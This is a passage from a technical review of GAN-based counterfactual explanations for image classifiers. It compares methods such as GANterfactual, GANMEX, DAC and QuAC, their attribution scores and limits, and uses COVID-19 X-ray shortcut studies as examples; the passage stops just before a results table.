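The real-or-fake output learns from images of all classes together, so it has no information about which class an image should belong to. The class signal in GANMEX therefore comes only from f. The reconstruction loss still uses a label to specify which class the generator should return the image to, but no part of the network learns from the labels what a class looks like. GANterfactual was designed to follow the classifier, but its two discriminators still learn from the labelled sets, as CycleGAN's do, and it uses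 f in addition to them.

| Method | What learns the classes from the labels | Role of f | Penalty on the size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanaswamy and colleagues | one discriminator per class | check after training | no |
| Eckstein and colleagues | one discriminator per class | filter after training | no |
| Mertes and colleagues | one discriminator per class | added loss | no |
| Zhao | class head | added loss | yes |
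| Shih and colleagues | nothing | replaces the class head | yes |

Matsui and colleagues' StarGAN belongs with Zhao's method, since it has both a class head and a loss for f.

Shih and colleagues, who use their images as reference points for attribution methods, also tested whether the images depend on f. They replaced the classifier's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting from the output. GANMEX's images changed as more layers were randomized. Images from a GAN trained without the classifier did not, because a generator that has never received the output of f can't respond to changes in it.

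*Conditional Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) gives its discriminator each real image with the class that the classifier f predicts for it, where other methods would supply the true label. The discriminator therefore learns how images that f classifies as pneumonia differ from those it classifies as healthy. The predicted classes include f's mistakes, which the true labels leave out. But the two groups may still differ in properties that f doesn't use. For example, if f relied only on the printed word "portable", every film in its pneumonia group would carry the word, but cloudy lungs would also be more common there because the two tend to occur together.

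### Changes that the classifier ignores

A classifier loss penalises the generator when the prediction of the classifier f fails to change. The loss depends on the translated image only through f's output, so it adds no penalty for changes that don't affect that output, however visible they are.

For the classifier that depends only on the word "portable", a plain CycleGAN might cloud the lungs without adding the word. The prediction then wouldn't change, and anyone who ran f on the image would notice that something was wrong. With GANterfactual's loss, the generator has to add the word. It still clouds the lungs, because D_Y has learned that pneumonia films have cloudy lungs and would otherwise reject the image. The prediction now changes because of the word, but the clouding looks like the reason. The loss gets the missing word into the image, but it also removes the failed flip that would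 have warned the user.

The penalties in Zhao's method and in GANMEX discourage superfluous changes, but they depend on how many pixels change and by how much their brightness changes. Clouding a lung therefore incurs a large penalty, while adding a small printed word incurs a small one. In this example the penalty would help, since it favours the word on which f relies. If f relied on the clouding instead, adding the superfluous word would barely increase the penalty.

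GANMEX also has the advantage that no label-trained discriminator rewards pneumonia features. Its real-or-fake output may still favour some changes that f ignores. For example, if nearly every real film with the word "portable" shows cloudy lungs, a film with the word and clear lungs will look unusual, and the generator can make it more realistic by adding cloudiness. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* raises the general problem that a counterfactual may reflect the generator's biases as well as the classifier, and that the two are hard to separate.

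### The risk of adversarial patterns

Narayanaswamy and colleagues' worry about encoded class information is well founded in principle, because a classifier loss uses the gradients of a fixed classifier to find changes that raise the target score, which is also how one makes an adversarial example. The rest of the training objective might prevent the generator from learning such adversarial changes.

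Zhao considers the danger and reports that adversarial examples did not appear, "probably because of two reasons". The first is that the GAN forces the generator's output to follow the distribution of natural images, which adversarial examples do not. The second is that the discriminator makes it difficult to fool f. Neither reason is very reassuring. Both works that Zhao cites for the second are about making adversarial examples with generative networks. The discriminators in Chu and colleagues' CycleGAN also did not prevent the hidden patterns in its street maps, because a discriminator can only discourage patterns that it has learned to detect.

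Zhao's digits show sensible strokes appearing and disappearing, so the generator evidently did more than add noise. But the same image can contain both a visible stroke and a faint pattern, and then it is unclear which one changed the prediction.

Shih and colleagues rely on the realism term to keep the search among plausible images, but their experiments suggest that this works only when the loss terms are balanced. With too little weight on the classifier loss, some translations failed, and with too much, the images were noisier and looked unrealistic. The weight that produces the highest flip rate may therefore not produce the best explanation.

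One could combine the two designs by training with f in the loss and then testing the translated images on a second classifier that was not used in training. If the second classifier's predictions changed about as often as f's, an adversarial pattern tailored to f would be unlikely to explain the changes. A low rate would be harder to interpret, since the second classifier might rely on other image properties.

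### Restricting the change or training the classifier too

*ABC-GAN* (Mindlin, Schilling and Cimiano, 2023) addresses superfluous changes. It adds a classifier loss to a CycleGAN and also restricts where the generator may alter the image. To set this restriction, it uses GradCAM++, a successor of Grad-CAM, which marks the regions that matter most to the classifier's prediction. For the classifier that depends on the word "portable", GradCAM++ should mark the corner of the film, and the lungs should stay unchanged.

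On bone X-rays, 99% of the translated images changed the prediction, the highest share among the methods Mindlin and colleagues compared. On the RSNA chest X-rays, they claim an advantage only in the size of the changes and in similarity to the original. The method is also limited by the quality of its heatmap, and the generator can still change texture, brightness and edges together within the marked region.

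In 2025, *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* made a related argument about counterfactual images in general. When changes are scattered over the whole picture, viewers can't draw definite conclusions from them and may pick out the ones that confirm what they already believe. The paper therefore allows changes only in a region chosen beforehand. If the prediction then changes, the edits in that region were enough to change it.

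*Counterfactual Image Generation for adversarially robust and interpretable Classifiers* (2023), from IBM Research and ETH Zürich, merges the classifier and the discriminator into one network with three outputs: undamaged, damaged and fake. The generator is trained to turn an image of an undamaged apple into one that this network classifies as damaged rather than fake, and vice versa, while changing as little as possible. Because the classifier keeps training on the generator's images, it can learn to label an adversarial pattern as fake, which a fixed classifier can't do.

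The best version classified about 98% of the apples correctly, the same as without joint training, and several of the jointly trained networks resisted adversarial attacks better than their ordinary counterparts. In a second test, on cracks in concrete, the difference between the original and translated images was compared with hand-drawn outlines of the cracks. It had an overlap score of 0.72, where 1 is a perfect match, while Grad-CAM scored 0.21. But because the outlines show where the cracks are, the score measures how well the method finds damage. It doesn't show what the classifier uses, which may well be less than the whole crack. Joint training also produces a new classifier, so it can't help a hospital understand the one it already has.

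### Training without the classifier in 2026

*Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (Murtaza, 2026) still leaves the classifier out of training. It modifies CycleGAN so that one generator turns a diseased scan into a healthy one and the other outputs a map of changes that restores the disease. The objective consists of two adversarial losses and a cycle loss. Murtaza nevertheless presents the maps as explanations of model decisions, and objects that classifier-based maps miss parts of an abnormality because a classifier can decide from a minimal set of features. That objection is fair for a radiologist who wants to see the whole tumour, but someone who wants to know what the classifier uses is looking for that minimal set.

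He and Gori (2026), in *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis*, argue that the classifier should be left out of training because its guidance steers the generated images towards its biases, such as shortcut features, and away from realistic differences between the classes. Their method encodes each image as a list of numbers and splits this code into a common part and a part specific to the class. During training, a discriminator learns to predict an image's class from the common part, while the network that splits the code learns to prevent this. To create a counterfactual, they keep the common part of a healthy brain scan, add the specific part of a scan with a tumour, and generate an image from the sum.

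A classifier that had no part in the training then changed its prediction for 95.3% of the scans to which the method added a tumour and for 91.4% of those from which it removed one. Those rates are close to GANterfactual's, so a method can leave the classifier out of training without having the plain CycleGAN's low flip rate. The best of the competing methods that used the classifier reached 97.7% and 89.5%, with much smaller changes to the image. However, tumours are an easy case because they are large and any competent classifier has to respond to them. For two retinal diseases that are harder to tell apart, the classifier assigned about 86% of the swapped images to the intended class.

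He and Gori describe counterfactual images as a way to explain classifiers, so their objection to shortcuts is odd. If a classifier relies on the word "portable", an explanation should show the word, and a method that filters out such biases will hide the problem. Their images are the same for every classifier, so a sound classifier and one that relies on a shortcut would receive identical explanations as long as the images changed both predictions.

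## From a pair of images to an attribution map and a score

In Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals (DAC), Eckstein and colleagues train the GAN without the classifier f. Once they have a pair of images, they use f's gradients to score each changed pixel, copy the highest-scoring parts of the original into the translated image, and measure how far f's prediction moves back toward its prediction for the original. The same pair can therefore produce different explanations for different classifiers.

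### Why the residual is not an attribution map

The easiest way to turn a pair of images into a map is to subtract one from the other. *Development of a deep learning method to identify acute ischaemic stroke lesions* does this with brain CT scans. The researchers altered a scan until their network's probability of a lesion fell below 0.01, subtracted the altered scan from the original, and displayed the 1% of voxels (three-dimensional pixels) that had changed most. They reasoned that the voxels most affected by the change of class carry the most information about it. Matsui and colleagues also present the difference between two brain-activity maps as the explanation.

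In the stroke study, the classifier's output determined how far the alteration went, but with a separately trained CycleGAN, f plays no part in the residual. The residual shows which pixels the generator changed and by how much, but not whether f's output depends on them. Suppose f relies only on the word "portable", and the generator brightens a pixel in the lung by 0.5 and a pixel in the printed word by 0.2. The residual ranks the lung pixel higher, although f ignores it.

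Eckstein and colleagues make the same point about real classes, where differences in brightness generally don't reflect how important a feature is to the classifier. In the documentation for their later software, they add that even a generator trained to preserve most of the image may alter regions that didn't need to change. They use the classifier to find the changes worth keeping.

### The counterfactual as a baseline

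Let x_R be a real image of class i and x_C its translation into class j. DAC keeps the pair only if the classifier f assigns x_R to class i and gives x_C a score of at least 0.8 for class j. It then adapts attribution methods that compare an image with a reference image, called the baseline.

One of these is integrated gradients, which usually takes a black image x₀ as its baseline. The attribution of pixel k is

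$$\mathrm{IG}_k(x_R)=(x_R-x_0)_k\int_0^1\frac{\partial f_i\bigl(x_0+\alpha(x_R-x_0)\bigr)}{\partial x_k}\,d\alpha.$$

As α rises from 0 to 1, the picture fades in from black. At each step, the program calculates how much the score for class i would rise if pixel k became slightly brighter. The pixel's attribution is the average of these values multiplied by its total change in brightness. The attributions of all pixels add up to the difference between the class i scores of x_R and the black image.

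A black baseline causes two problems. A black pixel always gets an attribution of zero because it matches the baseline, even if f relies on that spot being dark. The map also explains why the image scores higher for class i than a black image does, which is rarely what people want to know.

DAC replaces the black image with the other half of the pair:

$$\mathrm{D\text{-}IG}_k(x_R,x_C)=(x_C-x_R)_k\int_0^1\frac{\partial f_j\bigl(x_R+\alpha(x_C-x_R)\bigr)}{\partial x_k}\,d\alpha.$$

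The method interpolates from the original image to the counterfactual and tracks the classifier's score for the target class j. With only two classes, interpolating in the opposite direction and tracking the original class i would give the same map, because one score falls exactly as much as the other rises. With six classes, the two maps can differ.

The factor in front of the integral is the residual, and the integral is f's average sensitivity to the pixel. If the sensitivity is 0.02 for the lung pixel and 1.5 for the pixel in the word, their attributions are 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 and 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.30, so the pixel in the word now ranks first. A pixel's attribution is zero if the generator did not change it, and almost zero if f's average sensitivity to it is close to zero.

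The interpolated images are blends of the two images that no X-ray machine would produce, so f's gradients on them may not be typical of its behaviour on real images. The same is true when the interpolation starts from a black image.

Eckstein and colleagues adapted four other methods in the same way. Input × gradient uses a single gradient, which they take at the counterfactual, instead of the average along the path. DeepLift compares the activity of every neuron in f on the two images and passes the differences back to the pixels. Their version of Grad-CAM compares the values of a late layer on the two images, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the resulting coarse map by a finer one.

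### Copying regions back

An attribution map ranks the pixels, but it doesn't show how many of them are needed to account for the decision. DAC therefore sets a threshold and selects all pixels above it. The selection is a mask m, which is 1 for selected pixels and 0 elsewhere. Copying the selected part of the original into the counterfactual gives a hybrid image:

$$x_H=m\odot x_R+(1-m)\odot x_C,$$

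where ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. DAC then runs f on the hybrid and calculates how much of the original class's score has returned:

$$\Delta f(x_H)=f_i(x_H)-f_i(x_C).$$

A low threshold selects more pixels and usually restores more of the score. To find the best compromise, DAC tries a series of thresholds and chooses

$$m_{\min}=\arg\min_m\;|m|-\Delta f(x_H),$$

where |m| is the share of the image that the mask covers. Suppose that four thresholds give the following results.

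| Share of pixels copied back | Change in f's output | Mask size minus change |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.60 | −0.55 |
| 20% | 0.85 | −0.65 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The 20% mask has the lowest value, so DAC chooses it. Going from 5% to 20% increases the area by 0.15 and the output by 0.25. If the output had increased by only 0.10, DAC would have kept the 5% mask. The user sees the original region, the region that replaced it in the counterfactual, and how much f's output changes when the original region is copied back.

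The DAC score summarises the whole series. It is the area under the curve of change in output against mask size. Joining the four points with straight lines gives

$$0.05\times0.30+0.15\times0.725+0.80\times0.875\approx0.82.$$

At 100% the hybrid is the original image, so for a given pair, the curves of all attribution methods end at the same height. A method scores higher if its curve rises early, which means that small regions determine the decision. A curve that rose in a straight line to 0.90 would score 0.45.

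Earlier tests of attribution maps removed the highlighted pixels and checked whether the prediction got worse. Eckstein and colleagues cite the objection that, when it does, it is unclear whether the cause is the loss of a relevant feature or the unnatural look of an image with a hole in it. A hybrid image has no hole, because both versions of the region come from complete images. The two versions also line up, since one image is a translation of the other. Related methods swapped patches between two real images of different classes. Such images rarely have the same layout, so Eckstein and colleagues expect these swaps to leave more artefacts.

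### Results on digits, synapses and shapes

The score is most useful where people can't judge a map by eye, as with electron microscope images of fly synapses labelled by the neurotransmitter each synapse releases. *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster* reports that human annotators can't reliably identify the neurotransmitter from the image, while a network can. People therefore don't know which parts of a synapse a heatmap should highlight.

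Eckstein and colleagues tested DAC on these synapses, on MNIST handwritten digits, and on two artificial sets of shapes. In Disc-A, each picture contains one to six triangles, and the classifier decides whether the number is odd or even. In Disc-B, each picture contains two of three shapes (triangle, square and disk), and the class is the missing shape. The classifiers were VGG networks, a standard convolutional design. The table gives each method's average DAC score with the counterfactual and in its ordinary form, which uses only the original image.

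| Attribution method | MNIST | Synapses | Disc-A | Disc-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLift, counterfactual | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| DeepLift, ordinary | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Integrated gradients, counterfactual | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Integrated gradients, ordinary | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| Input × gradient, counterfactual | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Input × gradient, ordinary | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
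| Grad-CAM, counterfactual | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Grad-CAM, ordinary | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| Guided Grad-CAM, counterfactual | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Guided Grad-CAM, ordinary | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Residual | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Random masks | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

Using the counterfactual improved every attribution method on every dataset. On the synapse dataset, ordinary DeepLift barely beat random masks, and ordinary Grad-CAM did considerably worse than them.

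The comparison favours the counterfactual versions, however. Copying pixels back where the two images are identical enlarges the mask without changing f's output, so a map that is zero in those places has an advantage, whether or not it contains anything else about f. The residual has this advantage and no other, which makes it the fairer comparison. It ties with the best method on MNIST and comes within 0.05 of the best on both sets of shapes. Eckstein and colleagues explain that the CycleGAN often made minimal changes to such simple pictures, so nearly everything that changed was relevant. The gradients of f added much only on the synapses, where the score rose from 0.63 for the residual to 0.79 for DeepLift. Even there, Grad-CAM with the counterfactual scored 0.62, slightly less than the residual.

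The ranking also depends on the classifier's architecture. With a ResNet, Grad-CAM with the counterfactual scored 0.44 on MNIST, just below random masks at 0.46. On Disc-B, integrated gradients scored 0.98 with the counterfactual and 0.26 without it. Disc-A has no ResNet results because none of the ResNets learned to tell odd from even.

Disc-B shows why a pair of images can help when a class depends on something absent, since the second image can contain what is missing. Suppose a picture contains a triangle and a square, so the correct class is "no disk". An ordinary map has no disk to highlight and often marks both shapes, which adds nothing to what a user can already see. If the picture is translated into the class "no square", the result has to contain a triangle and a disk, so the generator has to remove the square and add a disk. The map can then leave out the triangle and mark the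 places where the square and the disk differ. If the disk took the square's place, copying that one region back from the original restores the square, removes the disk, and returns the prediction to "no disk".

In Disc-A, too, no single triangle makes the number of triangles odd. A counterfactual might add or remove one triangle, and the map would mark that change, which is only one of several that would have been sufficient.

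### One-against-one baselines in GANMEX

Shih and colleagues also replaced the black baseline, because they wanted to explain why an image belongs to one class rather than another specified class. They point out that it hardly helps to keep the black baseline and calculate attributions for the difference between the two class scores, which was a common approach. As a picture of a 0 fades in from black, it never looks like a 6, so the score for 6 stays near zero and subtracting it changes almost nothing. In their tests, maps with a black baseline varied only marginally with the target class.

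With GANMEX's translated image as the baseline, the attribution map for why a digit is a 0 rather than a 6 leaves out the C-shaped stroke that the two digits share. It marks the upper right, which the generator erased, and the lower loop, which the generator closed. Shih and colleagues changed only the baseline, not the attribution methods.

They also used the maps to examine f's mistakes. For a ship that f had misclassified as an aeroplane, they generated a version that f would classify as a ship and used it as the baseline. The map marked the pointed front and the place where a sea horizon was missing. DAC's benchmark excludes such cases because it only uses originals that f classifies correctly.

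When Shih and colleagues randomised the weights, the maps that integrated gradients, DeepLift and Occlusion (which blanks out pixels one at a time) produced with black baselines still showed the outline of the digit. With GANMEX baselines, the maps broke up. For integrated gradients, a likely reason is that the formula multiplies the integral by the image itself when the baseline is black, so the digit can show through whatever the gradients are.

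For a numerical test, Shih and colleagues used pictures of a pizza or a stop sign pasted onto a bedroom or a bamboo forest, and treated each of the four combinations as a class. When two classes share the pizza, only the scene can distinguish them, so the attributions should fall on the scene. The score is the average attribution per pixel in the shared part divided by the average in the part that differs. A perfect map would score 0, and a map with equal averages in both parts would score 1.

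| Baseline for integrated gradients | Object differs | Scene differs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | 0.711 | 2.440 | 1.591 |
| Nearest training image of the target class | 0.850 | 1.254 | 0.852 |
| Random training images of the target class | 0.610 | 1.074 | 0.846 |
| GANMEX image | 0.459 | 1.027 | 0.747 |

GANMEX has the best score in every column. But when the two classes differ in scene, its score of 1.027 means that a pizza pixel still gets about as much attribution as a scene pixel, even though the pizza can't distinguish those classes. Random training images, which need no generator, do nearly as well in that column.

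Other tests gave mixed results on whether a baseline close to the original image is better. In one test, Shih and colleagues inverted the brightness of pixels in order of attribution and measured how fast the difference between the two class scores fell. Over the first 100 pixels inverted in an MNIST digit, integrated gradients scored 1.42 with GANMEX, 1.25 with the nearest training image and 0.61 with a black image, where higher is better. On CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles, random training images did slightly better than GANMEX, scoring 0.52 against 0.49. Random images did much better in a test that alters single pixels and checks whether the effects match the attribution map, scoring 0.55 against 0.27 on house numbers.

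GANMEX takes much less computation to train than DAC when there are many classes. For the ten MNIST digits, Eckstein and colleagues trained 45 CycleGANs for DAC, each taking about five days on one graphics card. Shih and colleagues trained a single StarGAN for GANMEX in about five hours on a more powerful card. But GANMEX's generator must be retrained for every new classifier, while DAC's CycleGANs can be reused with any classifier of the same digits.

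### From comparing methods to ranking explanations

In December 2024, Adjavon, Eckstein and three co-authors presented *QuAC* (Quantitative Attribution with Counterfactuals), the Funke Lab's successor to DAC. Jan Funke, who leads the lab, co-authored both papers. Like DAC, QuAC trains a separate translation network and weights the changes with f. The team tried it on synthetic images of cells and on fly synapses. QuAC differs from DAC mainly in the picture the user receives and the purpose of the score.

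In DAC, the counterfactual is the generator's complete output, including any unnecessary changes. QuAC uses that output to build a final counterfactual, changing the original image only inside the mask, so the mask shows exactly where it differs from the original. Users no longer have to work out which visible changes to ignore.

Reversing the direction of copying can also change the mask, because DAC finds a region that is enough to restore the old class, while QuAC finds one that is enough to reach the new class. For example, an X-ray might have two opacities, either of which is enough for f to predict pneumonia, and the translation might clear both. In DAC, copying one opacity back into the cleared lungs restores the prediction, so the mask may contain only that one. In QuAC, clearing only one opacity doesn't change the prediction, so the mask has to contain both.

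Eckstein and colleagues averaged DAC scores over many images to compare attribution methods, while QuAC scores each explanation individually. In Funke Lab's *Scoring attributions using QuAC*, several attribution methods produce candidate regions, which the software turns into masks, counterfactuals and scores. It can then pick the best-scoring method for each image and rank the images by score. Funke Lab's *Interacting with QuAC results* shows how to keep, for example, only explanations that score above 0.9, or the ten best for a pair of classes.

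This is a sensible way to find clear examples among thousands of images, and it avoids committing to one attribution method when none is always best. But to find the ten best explanations, the software picks the highest-scoring method for each image and then the highest-scoring images. These explanations may therefore show a feature that f relies on in only a few conspicuous cases. Estimating how common the feature is also requires examining a random sample of images, including those with low scores.

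### Limits of the score

The selection starts earlier, with DAC's filter. Eckstein and colleagues acknowledge that translation could fail for a large fraction of images, and that studying only the successes may bias the results. With the plain CycleGAN's 38% flip rate on chest X-rays, the filter would have discarded at least 62% of the pairs.

The discarded images aren't a random sample either. Suppose f detects a disease by an enlarged structure in most patients and by a rough texture in a few, and the generator can alter only texture. All the surviving pairs would come from those few patients, so the maps would make f appear to rely on texture, and they could still get excellent scores.

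The filter also raises the scores. If f gives a real image 0.95 for its class, and the filter limits the counterfactual to at most 0.20 for that class, the curve must end at 0.75 or higher. Without the filter, a barely successful translation might have 0.45 for the original class, and its curve would end at 0.50. A score therefore depends on the classifier's confidence and the strength of the translation as well as on the map. Scores can be used to compare maps for the same pairs, but the higher scores on Disc-B do not show that its explanations are better than those for the synapses.

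DAC also tends to be higher when the classifier relies on compact features. Suppose f depends on the average brightness of the whole image, so that every part contributes equally. Copying back a tenth of the pixels would then restore about a tenth of the change in output. If the curve rises in a straight line to 0.90, even a perfect attribution map scores 0.45, about the same as the random masks in the experiments. The formula for the best mask would select no pixels, because each 1% of area gains only 0.9 percentage points of output. A low score can therefore mean that the map is poor or that the classifier uses a diffuse feature.

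Copying can introduce errors. If the counterfactual is slightly darker than the original, a patch copied between them has a visible border, and the border may change f's output. To reduce this effect, Eckstein and colleagues fill small gaps in the mask and blur its edge. The blur has a standard deviation of 11 pixels on synapse images 128 pixels wide, which makes fine detail hard to isolate. The random masks are only a partial control, since their shapes differ from those of the masks under test. A closer control would copy back a patch of the same size and shape from a region with low attribution, where the output ought to stay the same.

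Because DAC works with thresholds, it uses only the order of the attributions. Two maps that rank the pixels identically get the same score, even if one spreads the importance evenly and the other gives nearly all of it to one spot. These maps would look quite different to a person reading them as heatmaps. *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment* criticises perturbation tests in general for ignoring magnitude. It finds that this makes their scores inconsistent, and proposes a metric that compares the size of the attributions with the size of the model's response.

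The score also cannot reveal a feature that the generator left unchanged, because copying identical pixels back has no effect. The score can be close to 1 even when f relies on such a feature for other images of the same class.

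## When the translation shows the dataset and not the classifier

A generator may leave out a feature that the classifier f relies on. It may also change a feature that f ignores, such as the cloudy lungs when f depends only on the word "portable". Such changes are a normal result of training on labelled sets, because a discriminator penalises any detectable difference between generated and real images.

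### Why the images are the same for every classifier

Suppose a hospital takes most of its pneumonia X-rays with an older scanner, which gives slightly darker pictures and prints the side marker in a different typeface. The generator then learns to cloud the lungs, but also to darken the picture and change the marker. How strongly training pushes for each change depends on how easily the discriminator can detect the difference. A marker that always sits in the same corner may be easier to detect than a faint haze in the lung.

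If the hospital replaces f with another classifier, the translated images stay exactly the same, because a plain CycleGAN trains without f. Someone who sees only the images can't tell which classifier the hospital is using. The images may still support a good guess about what f uses, since f learned from similar data and probably uses some of the differences between the sets, but the guess would be the same for any other classifier trained on those data.

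Other explanation methods can have a milder form of this problem. *Looking in the mirror (2025)* warns that a method may introduce bias if it edits images through an external encoder that is not aligned with the classifier.

### Two cues and three classifiers

A small calculation shows how little a successful flip reveals. Let a be the clouding of the lungs and b the style of the marker. Both are −1 in every healthy image and +1 in every pneumonia image. A classifier multiplies each cue by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability of pneumonia:

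$$f(a,b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_a a+w_b b)}}.$$

The first classifier below uses only the lungs, the second only the marker, and the third uses both equally. The translation network turns a healthy image into a pneumonia image by changing both cues. The last two columns show each classifier's output after restoring one cue to its original value.

| Weights for a and b | Original image | Translated image | a restored | b restored |
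|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 0 and 3 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 1.5 and 1.5 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The outputs of all three classifiers rise from 0.05 to 0.95 on the same translated image. The classifiers also have the same accuracy on any test set in which the two cues always occur together, so a standard accuracy test can't distinguish them either. A counterfactual explanation has to flip the prediction, but the flip alone doesn't show that f relies on any particular change in the picture. Restoring the cues one at a time separates the three cases.

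Restoring one cue at a time can also mislead if either cue is enough by itself for a "pneumonia" prediction. If 3 is added to the weighted sum and both weights are set to 3, the original image still scores 0.05, but an image with only one of the two pneumonia cues scores 0.95. Restoring either the lungs or the marker therefore leaves the prediction at "pneumonia", so neither seems to matter. Adding each cue separately to the original image shows that both do. A complete test would try every combination, which takes 4 images for two cues and 1,024 for ten.

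These tests also require a way to change one cue without the other. Copying back the corner of the film restores the marker without changing the lungs. If b were the overall brightness, both cues would affect every pixel of the lung, so copying pixels back would restore both. One could instead rescale the translated image to match the original's brightness, but there may be no such simple operation for a scanner's characteristic grain.

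### COVID-19 classifiers that recognised the source of an X-ray

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. To find out what such networks had learned, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained classifiers in the same way in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their first dataset combined 408 COVID-19 images from websites and figures in scientific papers with 112,120 images without COVID-19 from a single American hospital, so every systematic difference between the sources coincided with the diagnosis. In an article by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), where the team worked, Janizek says that this allows a system "to just learn to recognize datasets".

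DeGrave and colleagues trained a CycleGAN on the two sets without using the classifiers. It made the lungs more opaque when it translated an image to COVID-19 and clearer in the other direction, as a radiologist would expect. But it also frequently added or removed annotations and laterality markers, the letters that identify the patient's left or right side, and changed the brightness at the edges of the image. They accurately call this part of their method "data interpretability", since the translations showed differences between the sources that a classifier could exploit. They took the changes in the lungs as evidence that neural networks can learn genuine signs of the disease, but a given classifier might not use them.

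DeGrave and colleagues then ran their classifiers on the translated images. The classifiers reliably predicted the new class, so the researchers concluded that the CycleGAN had altered most of the features the classifiers used. That is reasonable for the combined effect of the changes, but a classifier that relied only on the markers, or only on the lungs, would also have passed this test.

Their other tests provide the evidence for shortcuts. The classifiers lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from a second dataset, collected in the Valencia region of Spain. Simpler classifiers had the same problem. The drop remained when the team counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted evidence of COVID-19 in it, so different definitions of a positive case don't explain the drop. This is good evidence that the classifiers depended on something specific to their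 training data, but it doesn't identify what that was.

The classifiers could have performed well on outside data and still relied on shortcuts, because some shortcuts also work there. For example, the team found that networks can recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam through the body even in images from new hospitals. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both datasets, a classifier could use sex as a shortcut and perform well on both.

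Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the markers, the corners of the image, the diaphragm and the shoulders, which suggests that the classifiers were sensitive to those regions.

DeGrave and colleagues then changed single features by hand. In one test, they swapped the laterality markers between an image with COVID-19 and one without. They measured the effect in log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of COVID-19. The swap raised the log odds of the COVID-negative image by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and lowered the log odds of the COVID-positive image by 5.63, which divides the odds by about 280. They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four of these raised the negative image's log odds more than the marker did, and none lowered the positive image's log odds as much.

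The second test concerned posture. In the COVID-19 images, the shoulders tended to appear at the upper edge of the picture. When the team moved the shoulders of a negative image into its top corners, the log odds rose by 6.57, again more than with all but four of 1,000 random patches moved to the same place. The random patches control for the possibility that the classifier was reacting only to how strange an image with displaced shoulders looks.

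These edits show that the classifiers rely on a feature, since they change only that feature. They were possible because markers and shoulders occupy their own regions of the image. Lung opacity overlaps with the ribs and with the overall exposure of the image, so one can't cut it out and paste it elsewhere in the same way. The paper's conclusion that only a minority of the classifiers' performance came from genuine signs of disease is based on the drop in performance on outside data and on the shortcuts that carry over between datasets, not on an edit to the lungs.

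The second dataset suggests that drawing images from more closely related sources may not prevent shortcuts. It paired 96,270 images from one hospital in Valencia with 1,596 COVID-19 images from the same regional hospital system. The team had expected this to leave less room for shortcuts, but classifiers trained on these images also performed much worse on images from elsewhere.

### Tumours that appear and disappear

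The X-ray sources differed almost completely, but a generator also responds to smaller differences in how common a feature is. Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) demonstrated this with synthetic brain scans in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*. They trained networks to translate Flair images into T1 images, two types of MRI scan that show the same brain with different contrast. A correct translation would keep any tumour exactly where it was.

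Cohen and colleagues trained a series of CycleGANs on Flair and T1 images. They kept the share of Flair slices with a tumour at 50% and varied the share of T1 slices with one from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, training a CycleGAN for each. They then translated 300 new slices and used a separate classifier, with an accuracy of 80%, to detect tumours in the results. The classifier found more tumours in the translations when the T1 training images contained more. The CycleGAN trained with no tumours in the T1 images removed tumours from images of patients who had them, and the one trained with a tumour in every T1 image added tumours to images of healthy brains.

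They compared the CycleGANs with two kinds of network trained on matched pairs of scans. A GAN whose discriminator also received the source image gave more stable results than the CycleGANs, although its errors still varied with the share of tumours. A network trained only to minimise pixel differences was the least affected by that share, but it could not translate tumours properly if its training pairs had contained none.

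The classifier did not detect every error. For some brains, it classified the translations from all 33 networks correctly, even though the tumour visibly shrank or grew from one translation to the next.

Cohen and colleagues studied translation between types of scan, but translation between classes uses the same losses. Suppose 10% of healthy patients and 30% of pneumonia patients have a pacemaker. To match the pneumonia set, the generator would have to add a pacemaker to about two in nine of the healthy images that lack one. A pacemaker would then appear along with the cloudy lungs in some pairs, but not in most. Someone who looked at only one pair could easily mistake the pacemaker for a reason behind the classifier's decision, or miss it altogether.

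*Data synthesis and adversarial networks (2021)*, a review of GANs in cancer imaging, likewise suggests that such errors may occur because the discriminator has learned to detect features that are more common in one set of images. If someone has already outlined the important structures, the review suggests adding a loss that makes the generator reproduce them correctly. This can preserve a known tumour or pacemaker, but not a feature that no one has outlined.

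### A measured comparison with CycleGAN

Singla, Eslami and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the Black-box Smoothly*, criticise the CycleGANs of Narayanaswamy's and DeGrave's teams for being independent of the classifier. In their method, the generator receives an X-ray and a desired classifier output c between 0 and 1, and a classifier loss penalises the generator if the classifier's output for the new image differs from c. Raising c in steps produces a series of images whose predictions gradually change from negative to positive. The discriminator also uses the classifier's outputs, divided into ten ranges, whereas CycleGAN's discriminators use the two sets of images.

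They tested the methods on three findings: cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and edema (fluid in the lungs). The table shows the share of images for which f's output moved by more than 0.8. The second row comes from a separate experiment in which they removed the classifier consistency loss from their own method.

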